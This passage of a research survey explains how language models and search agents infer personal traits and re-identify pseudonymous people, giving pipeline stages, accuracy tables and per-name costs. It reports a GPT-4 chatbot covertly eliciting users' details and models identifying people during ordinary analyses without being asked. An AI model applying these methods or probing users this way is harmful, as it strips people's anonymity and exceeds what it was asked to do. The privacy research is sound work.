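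The researchers also created accounts spread evenly over four age groups, but X suspended all but 27 of them. GPT-4o got the age right for 45% of the remaining accounts, and o3 for 31%. These accounts were new and had few posts, which may explain part of the drop, but one would also expect a drop if base rates had inflated the survey results.

The result for gender is more convincing, with 78 to 79% accuracy in a survey that was 55% female. However, the models may have relied mainly on names and photographs. On the created accounts, they guessed gender about as well when X had suspended the account and only the name and photograph were visible.

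An older contest dataset gives better evidence that the writing itself reveals gender. It has recorded labels and equal numbers of men and women, so always guessing the same gender would be right only half the time. Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4, given 100 tweets per person, was right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the best specialised program in the 2018 contest, which was tested on a different sample.

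In another test, GPT-4 guessed one census field about foreign-born New Yorkers from a few others, such as area, job and income. It did better on all five traits tested than always choosing the most common answer would have. A model can therefore predict fairly well which traits occur together in the population. Relying on these patterns raises its average accuracy but leads to wrong guesses about people who are unusual for their job or town.

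It is harder to tell whether a model is relying on knowledge or on a stereotype. In one simulated chat from the same study, GPT-4 took clearing snow from a driveway as a hint that the user was male. The invented user was a man, so the guess would count as correct regardless of the reasoning. Stereotyped guesses may also score well on SynthPAI, because a model wrote its comments under instructions to make the traits show. Claude 3 Opus scored almost as well on it as GPT-4, so GPT-4's score doesn't come only from recognising its own style, but different models can share the same stereotypes.

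A fair test would include people who don't fit the stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) does this for age, using writers whose ages are on record. It reports that six frontier models misjudged age, that their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and that explaining their answers did not correct the errors. *DAIQ* (2025) has models guess a writer's traits from questions that contain no demographic clues, so the right response is to abstain.

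### Easy and hard traits

The table shows the percentage of correct first guesses for each trait. The first two columns come from single requests to GPT-4.

| Trait | GPT-4, real Reddit profiles | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98 | 93 | 96 |
| Place of birth | 93 | 88 | 95 |
| Relationship status | 92 | 79 | 93 |
| Location | 86 | 80 | 90 |
| Age | 78 | 69 | 85 |
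| Occupation | 72 | 74 | 98 |
| Education | 68 | 73 | 84 |
| Income | 63 | 67 | 79 |

Income is the hardest trait to infer in every column, although the Reddit figure is based on only 40 labels. Few people mention what they earn, and the same job can pay very different amounts. Occupation improved the most with AutoProfiler.

The 86% accuracy on location is more impressive than the 98% on sex, because a coin toss gets sex right half the time, while a random guess at someone's city is almost always wrong. It is also more worrying for privacy, because location narrows the anonymity set more. Sex gives about one bit of information about who the writer is, while living in Melbourne, a city of about five million people, gives nearly 11.

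### What a profile can do without a name

A profile can do harm even if nobody attaches a name to it. A company that stores chats already knows which account wrote them, so it can use inferred traits to target that account with advertisements or political messages. A fraudster can infer that a pseudonymous user is lonely or in debt and send them a story tailored to that. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 traits, including clinical ones, from a single conversation.

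A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this with 20 invented users told not to reveal their location, age or sex. A GPT-4 chatbot with a hidden instruction to learn these traits guessed them correctly 59% of the time.

Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed more sensitive details, such as family or health problems, tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. A profile of such a user can contain intimate details and still fit thousands of people.

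Even a detailed profile describes everyone who fits it, so it does not by itself identify a person. Some of its traits may also be wrong, and one wrong trait is enough to exclude the right person from a search. If each of four traits has an 85% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 52% of the time.

Du and colleagues tried by hand to find the real names of the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles. They entered the inferred traits as search filters on LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names, and found fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single candidate, whose age and language also fitted. The researchers did not contact any users, so this match is unconfirmed. They did not narrow the search to one candidate for any of the other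 nine.

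## Matching anonymous accounts to known people

Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand for only ten people. Lermen and colleagues automated this kind of comparison and ran it for thousands. Their program takes one person's profile and looks for the same person in a candidate pool, the set of people or accounts it searches. It then returns one candidate or abstains.

Matching an anonymous account to a LinkedIn profile re-identifies the account's owner because the profile has a real name on it, but a match between two pseudonymous accounts only links them to each other.

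The paper also tests an agent that searches the open web instead of a fixed pool. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues have since built agents that write whole dossiers on people (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). A fixed pool is less realistic, but it lets researchers measure what each step contributes and how the results change with the number of candidates.

### The four stages

In the first stage, a language model extracts a short profile from an account's posts. For Reddit users with long histories, a cheaper model first discards comments that reveal nothing about the writer, and a stronger one turns the rest into a list of lasting traits such as town, job and hobbies. The Netflix attack didn't need this stage because its data was already structured.

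The second stage searches the pool for similar profiles, using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Training arranges the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

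The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Runs an optician's shop, Leeds" and "sells glasses in West Yorkshire" have no words in common, but their embeddings would be close. Comparing two lists takes very little computation, so the program can rank tens of thousands of candidates for each query (the profile it is trying to match).

A single similarity score leaves out many details that could tell two people apart. Two software engineers in Seattle with dogs and small children will have similar embeddings even if one grew up in Brazil and the other in Norway. In one of the paper's tests, the right candidate ranked first for only about 60% of queries but was among the top 15 for about 80%. The search stage is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist.

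In the third stage, a model reasons about the shortlist. In the LinkedIn test, a cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 shortlisted candidates or abstains, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, then checks the chosen candidate against the query. The paper illustrates this kind of comparison with an invented film. The query rates the film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gives it 8 and likes the visuals, while another gives it 6 and mentions the same actor and rooftop scene. Both ratings are one point away from the query's, so only the remarks distinguish the two candidates.

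The fourth stage, calibration, determines how far to trust each match. Every match gets a confidence score, and the program abstains when the score is below a cut-off. "Recall at 99% precision" is the share of queries the program matches correctly when the cut-off is high enough for 99% of its matches to be right. The researchers could find this cut-off because they knew the correct matches, but a real attacker would have to estimate it from other accounts.

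The simplest confidence score is one that the model itself states. For the long Reddit histories, the team ran a tournament instead. Each player in the tournament is a proposed match, meaning two profiles that may belong to one person. In each game, a small model compares two proposed matches and picks the more plausible one. The players' ratings *r* follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking:

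P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ))

A proposed match gains rating points when it wins a comparison, and gains more when it beats a highly rated match. Each round pairs matches with similar ratings, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do with players, because comparing a very plausible match with a very implausible one reveals little. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons add up to about 37,500, while comparing every proposed match with every other would take about 12.5 million. The program then accepts matches from the top of the ranking down. This method needs a large batch of queries, so it helps someone linking accounts across a whole forum but not someone with a single target.

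### Tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues needed accounts for which they already knew the correct match, because nobody can check a match for a user who has never revealed their identity.

The first dataset pairs 987 LinkedIn profiles with the Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to them. Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the accounts. The program is given a LinkedIn profile and has to find the matching account among about 89,000 active ones. A stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous posts would face the same task.

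The researchers made the other two datasets by splitting Reddit accounts in two. The film dataset covers 9,781 people who posted in 2024 in both Reddit's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, such as the horror forum. Each account is split into its posts in the main forum and its posts in the smaller ones.

The third dataset splits accounts by date. The researchers took 5,000 users with at least three years of activity and left out a year in the middle, so that users would not be discussing the same news in both halves. Each half had at least 100 comments. The researchers added the later halves of 5,000 other accounts as decoys, which made a pool of 10,000.

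Both kinds of dataset probably make matching easier than it would be in practice. People who link to their own LinkedIn profile aren't trying to stay anonymous, and a person with a secret second account may behave differently on it. Every query in these tests also had a true match in the pool, which makes high precision easier to reach.

### What the reasoning stage adds

The table shows recall, in percent, at three levels of precision. "Netflix-style" is an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, which scores candidates by the rare features they share with the query.

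| Test and method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn to Hacker News, 89,000 candidates** | | | |
| Netflix-style | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Embedding search | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| **Reddit histories split by date, 10,000 candidates** | | | |
| Netflix-style | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Embedding search | 38.3 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
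| Search and reasoning | 47.8 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3 | 47.6 | 38.4 |
| **Reddit film forums, 9,781 candidates** | | | |
| Search and reasoning | 8.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

In the LinkedIn test at 99% precision, the Netflix-style method found one of the 987 people and embedding search found about 43. Adding reasoning to the search raised that to about 445, with four or five wrong matches.

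The first step of that comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers and schools, while the embeddings covered a whole biography. Part of the gain from search therefore comes from richer input. In the film test, the older method found almost nobody at 99% precision. Lermen and colleagues write that both methods used the same extracted titles, ratings and dates in this test, but their invented example of the reasoning stage also includes the users' remarks, so this comparison may not be quite even either.

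The reasoning stage roughly doubled recall at 90% precision and increased it tenfold at 99%. The difference arises because this stage both picks a better candidate and supplies the confidence score. Embedding search alone finds many of the right accounts, but its confidence score is the gap in similarity between its top two candidates, which was a poor sign of whether a match was right.

At 90% precision, GPT-5.2's recall was about the same with low reasoning effort (55.0%) as with high effort (54.2%). At 99% precision, high effort raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly with rejecting similar but incorrect matches in this test. In the film test, high effort raised recall at every precision level, from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%.

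The effects of the two steps are easier to tell apart in the split histories, where sorting good matches from bad ones contributed more than choosing better candidates. At 99% precision, having a model choose from a shortlist of 15 raised recall only from 16.0% to 20.3%. Sorting the matches with a tournament then raised it to 38.4%.

A tournament refereed by a weaker model can do worse than a stronger model's confidence scores. On the film data, the small GPT-5-mini refereed thousands of comparisons and reached 0.7% recall at 99% precision, compared with about 3% when GPT-5.2 rated its confidence in each match.

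The 45.1% recall for LinkedIn is uncertain because the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same method, pool and precision, and the paper does not explain the difference. At 99% precision, 33.0% recall allows three wrong matches and 45.1% allows four, so one or two wrong matches made with high confidence could account for the gap. A range of 33% to 45% is a safer summary. At 90% precision, the two analyses agree closely, with recall of 54.2% and 55.2%.

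### How the amount posted changes the risk

The film test has the lowest recall because its profiles contain only opinions about films. A career is more revealing, since few people share the same series of employers and schools. At 90% precision, the program found over half the people in the LinkedIn test but only 8.5% in the film test, even though the film pool was about one-ninth the size.

That 8.5% is an average over people who differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table groups them by the number of films they discussed in both halves of their account.

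| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The average is low because nearly half the people had only one film in common, and it would be even lower if the researchers had included people with none. For the small group with ten or more, tastes in film alone were enough to link almost half the accounts. People with many films in common have usually also posted more overall, so the table does not isolate the effect of the films.

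Mentioning a film in conversation still does much less to identify a person than rating one did in the Netflix data, where two dated ratings were usually enough. Reddit users rarely give a score, so a model has to estimate one from the tone of their comments. Dates can be approximate because a person may discuss the same film over several months. Narayanan and Shmatikov also took their test ratings from the same record they were trying to find, while a Reddit user's remarks about a film can vary from one forum to another.

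### How recall falls as the pool grows

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. Some push the right account off the shortlist, and others are similar enough to mislead the model that makes the choice.

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the LinkedIn test with smaller pools. These are the recall figures at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Embedding search |
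|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The last two rows come from straight lines that the researchers fitted to the measured results. For search and reasoning with *N* candidates, the line is

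recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. For embedding search alone it costs about fourteen.

*AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, calls this projection purely speculative. It argues that the reasoning stage could fail faster than a straight line predicts because denser pools contain more near-matches. The line rests on six data points, not four as the post claims, and recall fell by eight percentage points between 10,000 and 89,000 candidates, much as the line predicts. That makes the figure for a million candidates plausible, because that is only about eleven times the largest pool tested. The figure for 100 million is much less certain, because that is more than a thousand times the largest pool.

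For the split Reddit histories, the extrapolation gives about 35% recall at 90% precision with a million candidates. The researchers think an attacker on a platform such as Reddit would still face about that many candidates after some rough filtering. The extrapolation uses only three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000, and the researchers warn of large margins of error. In a blog post about the work, Lermen and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with enough computing power, such methods would already scale to entire platforms, though the paper has no measurements at that scale.

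Pool size also matters for the paper's best-known figure, "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", which the abstract does not tie to a dataset. The two closest results for the full method are 67.3% on the split Reddit histories with 10,000 candidates and 68.3% on LinkedIn with the pool cut to 1,000. The Reddit result is the likelier source, because it is the highest for any full dataset and the abstract contrasts the 68% with "near 0%" for older methods, which scored 0.4% on that test. The abstract that Lermen and colleagues have on the site of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is consistent with this, since it names only the LinkedIn and film tests and gives no recall figures. If the Reddit result is the source, the 68% measures how often the program linked two halves of one pseudonymous account. The comparable figure for matching an account to a real name in a pool of 89,000 is about 55%.

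### Whether the models already knew the accounts

Some of the success could come from memorization, because the models may have trained on the same posts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They argue that memorization alone cannot explain the results, since more reasoning effort improved them. flyingpenguin objects that the paper never separates memorization from reasoning, and that if GPT-5.2 had trained on these profiles, the attack would partly test its memory.

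More recent evidence weakens the argument from reasoning effort. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, without web access or a list of candidates. Accuracy depended on both reasoning effort and how much of a person's writing was in the training data. If effort also helps a model use what it remembers, a gain from effort is weak evidence of how much of the result comes from memory.

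Memory is less likely to explain the earlier results. Fable 5.2 is almost a year newer than GPT-5.2, and it worked from the original comments. In the LinkedIn and split-history tests, the models compared summaries, which lack most of the wording that might trigger a memory.

Even if the training data did not include LinkedIn, it may still contain the matches the program had to find, because the test includes only people who had posted the address of their LinkedIn profile on Hacker News. The researchers removed these addresses from the test profiles, but they could not remove any trace of them from the models' weights. A test on accounts opened after the models' training would show how much this matters.

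The paper points out that people whose posts are in the training data are exposed whether or not memory of those posts helped the model identify them. If memory did help, these figures overstate the risk for people who have new accounts or post on sites that developers have not collected.

flyingpenguin also argues that a few false details about location or work would make the method collapse, because it takes what people post about themselves at face value. Neither the post nor the paper tests this. A false home town would probably lower the similarity score, but a history of several hundred comments contains many other clues, and a user would have to plant the false ones before anyone copied the account. Other researchers would also find it hard to check the published results, because the team withheld its matching code and processed data to prevent misuse.

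## Agents that search the web for a person's identity

The matching program that Lermen and colleagues built can only find people already in its candidate pool. An agent with a search engine starts without a pool and looks for candidates on the open web.

The agent first writes a profile of the facts that a text states or implies about a person, such as a job, a region and an unusual hobby. It turns parts of the profile into search queries, reads the resulting pages and notes the names of people who might fit. Then it compares each candidate with the rest of the profile, which often leads it to search again with new queries. It stops when one candidate fits well enough to name, or abstains if none does.

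Suppose an agent is looking for the optician from the forum. A search for choirs in the city might find a page that lists a choir's members by name and job. If one of them is an optician, a second search might find a staff page with that person's graduation year, and the agent can rule them out if the year doesn't fit someone in their early thirties. The choir's page supplies names, as did the voter list that Sweeney bought. Sweeney had to know which list to buy, but an agent can try dozens of pages in a few minutes.

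Searching also gets around the reversal curse. A model that cannot recall an optician's name from a description can search for "optician" and "Leeds", find the staff page and read the name there.

### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether an agent could still find the research.

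A model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication. For each of them, an agent searched the web for matching publications and rated each one from "very low" to "very high", with reasons for and against. Li repeated the search until it produced no new "very high" matches. Seven interviews had one, and Li accepted six of these after reading both the interview and the publication. The seventh project was apparently still under review, and the agent had instead found earlier work by many of the same authors.

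These six matches are publications, which do not always identify the interviewee. Some are theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves an anonymity set of five unless the interviewee also reveals their role in the project.

A research project makes a good quasi-identifier because it combines specialist terms, a narrow problem and a distinctive result, and the researchers usually publish all of these under their own names. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions added to the risk by drawing out details that participants had not given at first. (Li reported the matches to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts.)

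Other researchers have since used the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. It named 11 people and abstained or refused in the other 22 cases, and the team accepted nine of the names. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists, but they cannot tell whether these are the people Li found, because neither team has disclosed any names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) kept 53 interviews from the full set of 1,250, judged traceable to one person or a small group.

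None of these researchers knew who the interviewees were, so every count depends on somebody checking the agent's answers by hand. That person compares the interview with the candidate's public record, which is much the same evidence the agent used. The check can expose a contradiction, as it did for two of the 11 names, but it is less likely to catch a mistake when the interviewee is a colleague of the candidate with a similar record. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent found 50% more scientists than Li's, but add that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

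### Accounts whose owners are known

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model first summarised each user's posts and removed anything that directly identified them. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86, which gives 67% recall at 90% precision. These counts add up to 337, and the paper does not explain the missing case.

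The editing removed personal websites, account names and code repositories from the summaries, and replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. It left in universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Lermen et al. say the edited summaries are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

In the earlier test with a fixed pool of 89,000 accounts, recall at the same precision was about 55%. That figure can't be compared closely with the web search's 67%, because the tests used different samples and one went from an account to a name while the other went from a name to an account. But the web search would probably have done much worse if agents needed a ready-made pool.

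Two small Reddit tests gave lower figures. The agent correctly named 13 of 25 academics, named five wrongly and abstained on seven. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get comments on their CVs, it correctly named nine, named one wrongly and abstained on 26. Many of those 36 wrote only about software engineering in general, and their posts mentioned no employer or project after the direct identifiers were removed.

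These experiments do not show why an agent succeeds or fails because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, they cannot separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Each run also gives only one combination of precision and recall, so the results do not show how many people the agent would still identify at 99% precision.

### Invented interviews about real people

Wen and Li addressed both problems in October 2026 with AgentDoxx, a set of 822 invented interviews about real people. They began with Reddit's r/IAmA forum, where people introduce themselves and take questions, and chose users whose posts linked to at least one working web page about them. A model extracted facts about each person from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote an interview, modelled on Anthropic's, in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work. Wen and Li instructed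 the model to hint at direct identifiers without stating them.

Two other models flagged any remaining identifiers, and human reviewers checked the flagged interviews. The researchers removed all personal names. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. About 31% of the extracted facts appeared openly in the interviews and another 22% indirectly. Thirty people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 of Anthropic's real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

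Wen and Li know who each interview is about, so they can score every answer. However, their subjects are unusually visible. All had introduced themselves to strangers online, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors.

The experiment covered nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned and whether it could search the web. Eleven configurations could search up to ten times per interview. All searches went through the same search engine, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA, where the answer would have been easy to find. They openly asked every model to identify the interviewee.

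The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people, or nearly 400 of the 822. Two of them used models with openly available weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The other three used two versions of Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting. Anyone with enough hardware can run the two open models privately, so that no company can monitor their use.

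These percentages come from lenient scoring. A model could suggest several people for one interview, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested an average of about 2.5 names per interview. The scoring also accepted names with similar spelling, and would have matched "John Stone" to "John Smith", so a few wrong names may have counted as right.

Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li attribute the gap to public records, in which a professor's university, field and publications together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. But the interviews also included a smaller share of the known facts about actors than about most other groups, perhaps because film credits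 rarely come up in a conversation about AI at work.

### Finding a name or checking one

Three of the open-weight models could name 15 to 28% of the people with search switched off, so some of the successes with search must come from memory. Wen and Li distinguished memory from search by when the name first appeared. If a model put the person's name in a query before any search result had contained it, they called the case corroboration, because the model was checking a name it already had. If the name appeared in the results first and the model then searched for it, they called the case discovery.

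For Kimi K3, corroboration accounted for 22.4% of all interviews and discovery for 19.1%. GLM-5.3 Flash had about 21% of each. Discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration for the two Gemini models and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting. (In the remaining successes, the model never searched for the name.)

To check the labels, the researchers reran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash without search. Both models still named about 80% of the people in their corroboration cases, but only 25% (Kimi K3) and 18% (GLM-5.3 Flash) of those in their discovery cases. The timing is therefore a good but imperfect guide to whether a model needed the web. For these two models, keeping a person's details off the searchable web would prevent only about half of the correct identifications.

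Most failures happen because the agent never finds a page about the right person. Even in the best configuration, the person's name appeared in the search results for only 53.3% of the interviews. When it did appear, the models gave the right name 91.2% of the time. That figure seems to include cases where the name appeared only because the model had searched for it, which makes recognising the right person look a little easier than it is.

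The effect of more reasoning supports the same conclusion. Wen and Li ran two of the models at a low and a high setting:

| Model and reasoning effort | Person appeared in the results | Model gave the right name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high | 43.1% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest | 53.3% | 48.1% |

In all four rows, the models correctly named 90 to 93% of the people they found. Extra reasoning helped them find more people but did not make them better at recognising someone they had found. At the higher settings, the models were much more likely to take a name from one set of results and search for it next.

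Longer searches did not always produce better results. The five best configurations scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another, although the slowest took 258 seconds per interview on average and the fastest took 41.

### Using the model's own confidence

A list of suggested names is of little use to an attacker if most of them are wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45% of the suggested names were correct. But the models also rated their confidence in each name, and Wen and Li found that 89 to 97% of the names rated "high" or "very high" were correct.

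This filter also discards some correct names, and how many depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting gave a confident answer for 36% of the interviews, or about 300 people, and roughly 94% of those answers were right. An attacker with a thousand transcripts could therefore keep only the confident answers and have a long, mostly accurate list of names.

Web pages also give a model grounds for confidence. With search, Kimi K3 gave confident answers for 39% of the interviews, compared with 12% without it, and precision stayed above 90% in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, by contrast, became overconfident without search. It rated its confidence as high for a larger share of the names it gave, and the precision of its "very high" ratings fell from 99% to 55%.

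The meaning of a rating also varies between models. Of the names Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high", 97% were correct, compared with only 44% of those it rated "high".

### What each name costs

Li reports that each attempt to identify a scientist from an interview cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. Wen and Li give running times but no prices.

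*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), a Swiss experiment on location data, gives the most precise cost figures. The researchers recruited 43 people who agreed to be targets, without first checking how visible they were online, and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. Agents worked out the two addresses from this data, looked up the home in a register of buildings, and searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who fitted both places. The system stopped early if the evidence was too weak, for instance when the home was in a large block of flats.

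The agents named 19 of the 43 participants, 18 of them correctly. The researchers had searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 could be identified, so the agents found 72% of those and 42% of the whole group. The 95% precision is only a rough figure because there were so few participants, and a home address is a much stronger clue than most people reveal in a forum post. But unlike the r/IAmA users, these people had not introduced themselves to the public.

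The table divides the total cost of each experiment by the number of correct answers.

| What the agent had | Attempts | Correct answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' interviews | 24 | 6 publications | under $0.50 | under $2 |
| Edited Hacker News profiles | 338 | 226 names | $1–4 | $1.50–6 |
| Location traces | 43 | 18 names | $2.24 | $5.35 |

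The first row assumes one attempt per interview, and Li's repeated searches may have cost more. All the figures exclude the work of building the system and checking its answers. In the Swiss experiment, each attempt took 17 minutes on average and ran without supervision. With four attempts running at a time, the agents processed all 43 people in a day.

### Netflix and AOL again

Ko and colleagues used agents to repeat the two best-known attacks of the 2000s. For the Netflix attack, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random and gave the agent a few ratings from one of them, after changing half of those ratings by one star and shifting the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to find the matching record, which would link two sets of ratings but not name the subscriber. It could write and run programs but could not search the web, and its instructions described only in general terms what to compare.

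| Known ratings | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 56.0–60.2% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 90.5–91.8% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.7–97.1% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3–98.8% |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the comparison for two ratings, 79.2% against 56.0%. The 56.0% comes from a version of the original method that allows dates to differ by 14 days, although the test shifted them by up to 21. A fairer comparison is with the version that allows 21 days, which scored 60.2%. The original method also abstains when its two best candidates are close, and the test counts an abstention as a failure. Claude 4.5 lost points similarly because it often didn't choose between several candidates.

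With four or more ratings, the methods differ little, and identifying someone in a pool of 1,000 is far easier than in the 480,189 records that Narayanan and Shmatikov searched. More importantly, the attack now takes little skill. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a scoring formula, while the agents worked from a plain-language description of the task.

In the AOL test, the agent had to name real people. Ko and colleagues looked for long search histories with clues to a location and removed any in which the searcher had apparently typed their own name. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini searched the web for the people behind them, and the researchers corroborated ten of the names it gave from public evidence. Typical clues were searches about someone's own business that matched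 a public register, or the title of an unusual creative project.

This result does not give a re-identification rate for AOL's users as a whole. The researchers chose the 40 histories because they looked identifiable, and nobody confirmed the ten names with the people themselves. It is also unclear how large a group the 40 came from, because the paper reports that about 1.6 million histories remained after its first filter, more than twice the number of accounts AOL released.

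A much larger test on recent search data had a very different result. EU law requires Google to share search records with competitors, in a form the European Commission has specified to protect users. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people in a sample of these records. They compiled profiles of 98,501 named people, mostly from programmes of conferences and other public events, and used language models to look for searches those people might have made. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and Google checked the proposed matches against its account data.

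The team proposed matches for 1,972 people. Google confirmed 93 of these, rejected 1,118 and could not confirm or reject the other 761. The attack therefore found 0.094% of its targets, and only about 8% of the matches Google could settle were correct. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, worth roughly €105. When the researchers started from the records instead, as Ko and colleagues had done with AOL, they investigated 24 records and suspected a match in two, neither of which Google checked.

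The main difference between AOL's and Google's records is probably how much of a person's activity stays together. This matters because an agent can combine weak clues only if it can tell they come from the same person. AOL's numbered accounts linked up to three months of searches, while Google's records break each history into pieces of at most three searches. Most of the confirmed matches covered only one piece.

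### Chat logs, and matches that nobody asked for

Chatbot conversations can also contain many clues about one person. Ko and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to a Gemini agent with web access. The agent named one person by combining a location, an institution, a research topic and the timing of career events. The researchers could confirm the name was correct because the group had at most 12 possible users. The result is not a rate of one in 30, because one user may have written several of the conversations.

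In all the experiments described so far, the goal was to find a match. Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether models identify people when the user has asked for something else. Each case has two invented tables, which might be a shop's purchase records by customer and an anonymous log of product reviews. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five features, two of which are rare enough to reveal the match.

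The model then receives one of three requests. An ordinary request might be to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more. The others openly ask for a match, either for anyone who is in both tables or for one particular customer. This is how often the models identified the right person, averaged over 60 pairs of tables:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
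| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

In ordinary analyses, Claude 4.5 identified someone 77% of the time without being asked to, compared with 13% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was almost as good at identifying people when explicitly asked, so greater skill at matching does not explain the difference. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter. Its instructions seem to matter too, since telling Claude 4.5 to protect privacy reduced its rate on ordinary requests to 7%.

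The small tables make matching much easier than it would be in a real company. Finding one customer among ten records takes only 3.3 bits of information, compared with 19 for the full Netflix data. Ko and colleagues also kept only tasks that a model could not complete from one table alone. An analyst who has to combine two tables will look for records that belong together, and there was only one such pair. The 77% is evidence that a model may identify someone during routine work, but it does not measure how often that would happen with thousands of customers, many of whom resemble one another.

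## Naming the author of an unsigned text

A writer who reveals no facts about their life still has habits of spelling, grammar and word choice. Authorship attribution means naming the writer of a text from its style and content. It can work even when the text contains nothing an agent could search for.

### How style identifies a writer

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, relies heavily on function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "while", which occur in texts on any subject. The optician probably uses them at much the same rate when complaining about customers as when describing choir practice, and few people know their own rates well enough to change them. Spelling, punctuation and syntax also provide clues. One person writes "whilst", another puts spaces around dashes, and a third often leaves out the subject of a sentence.

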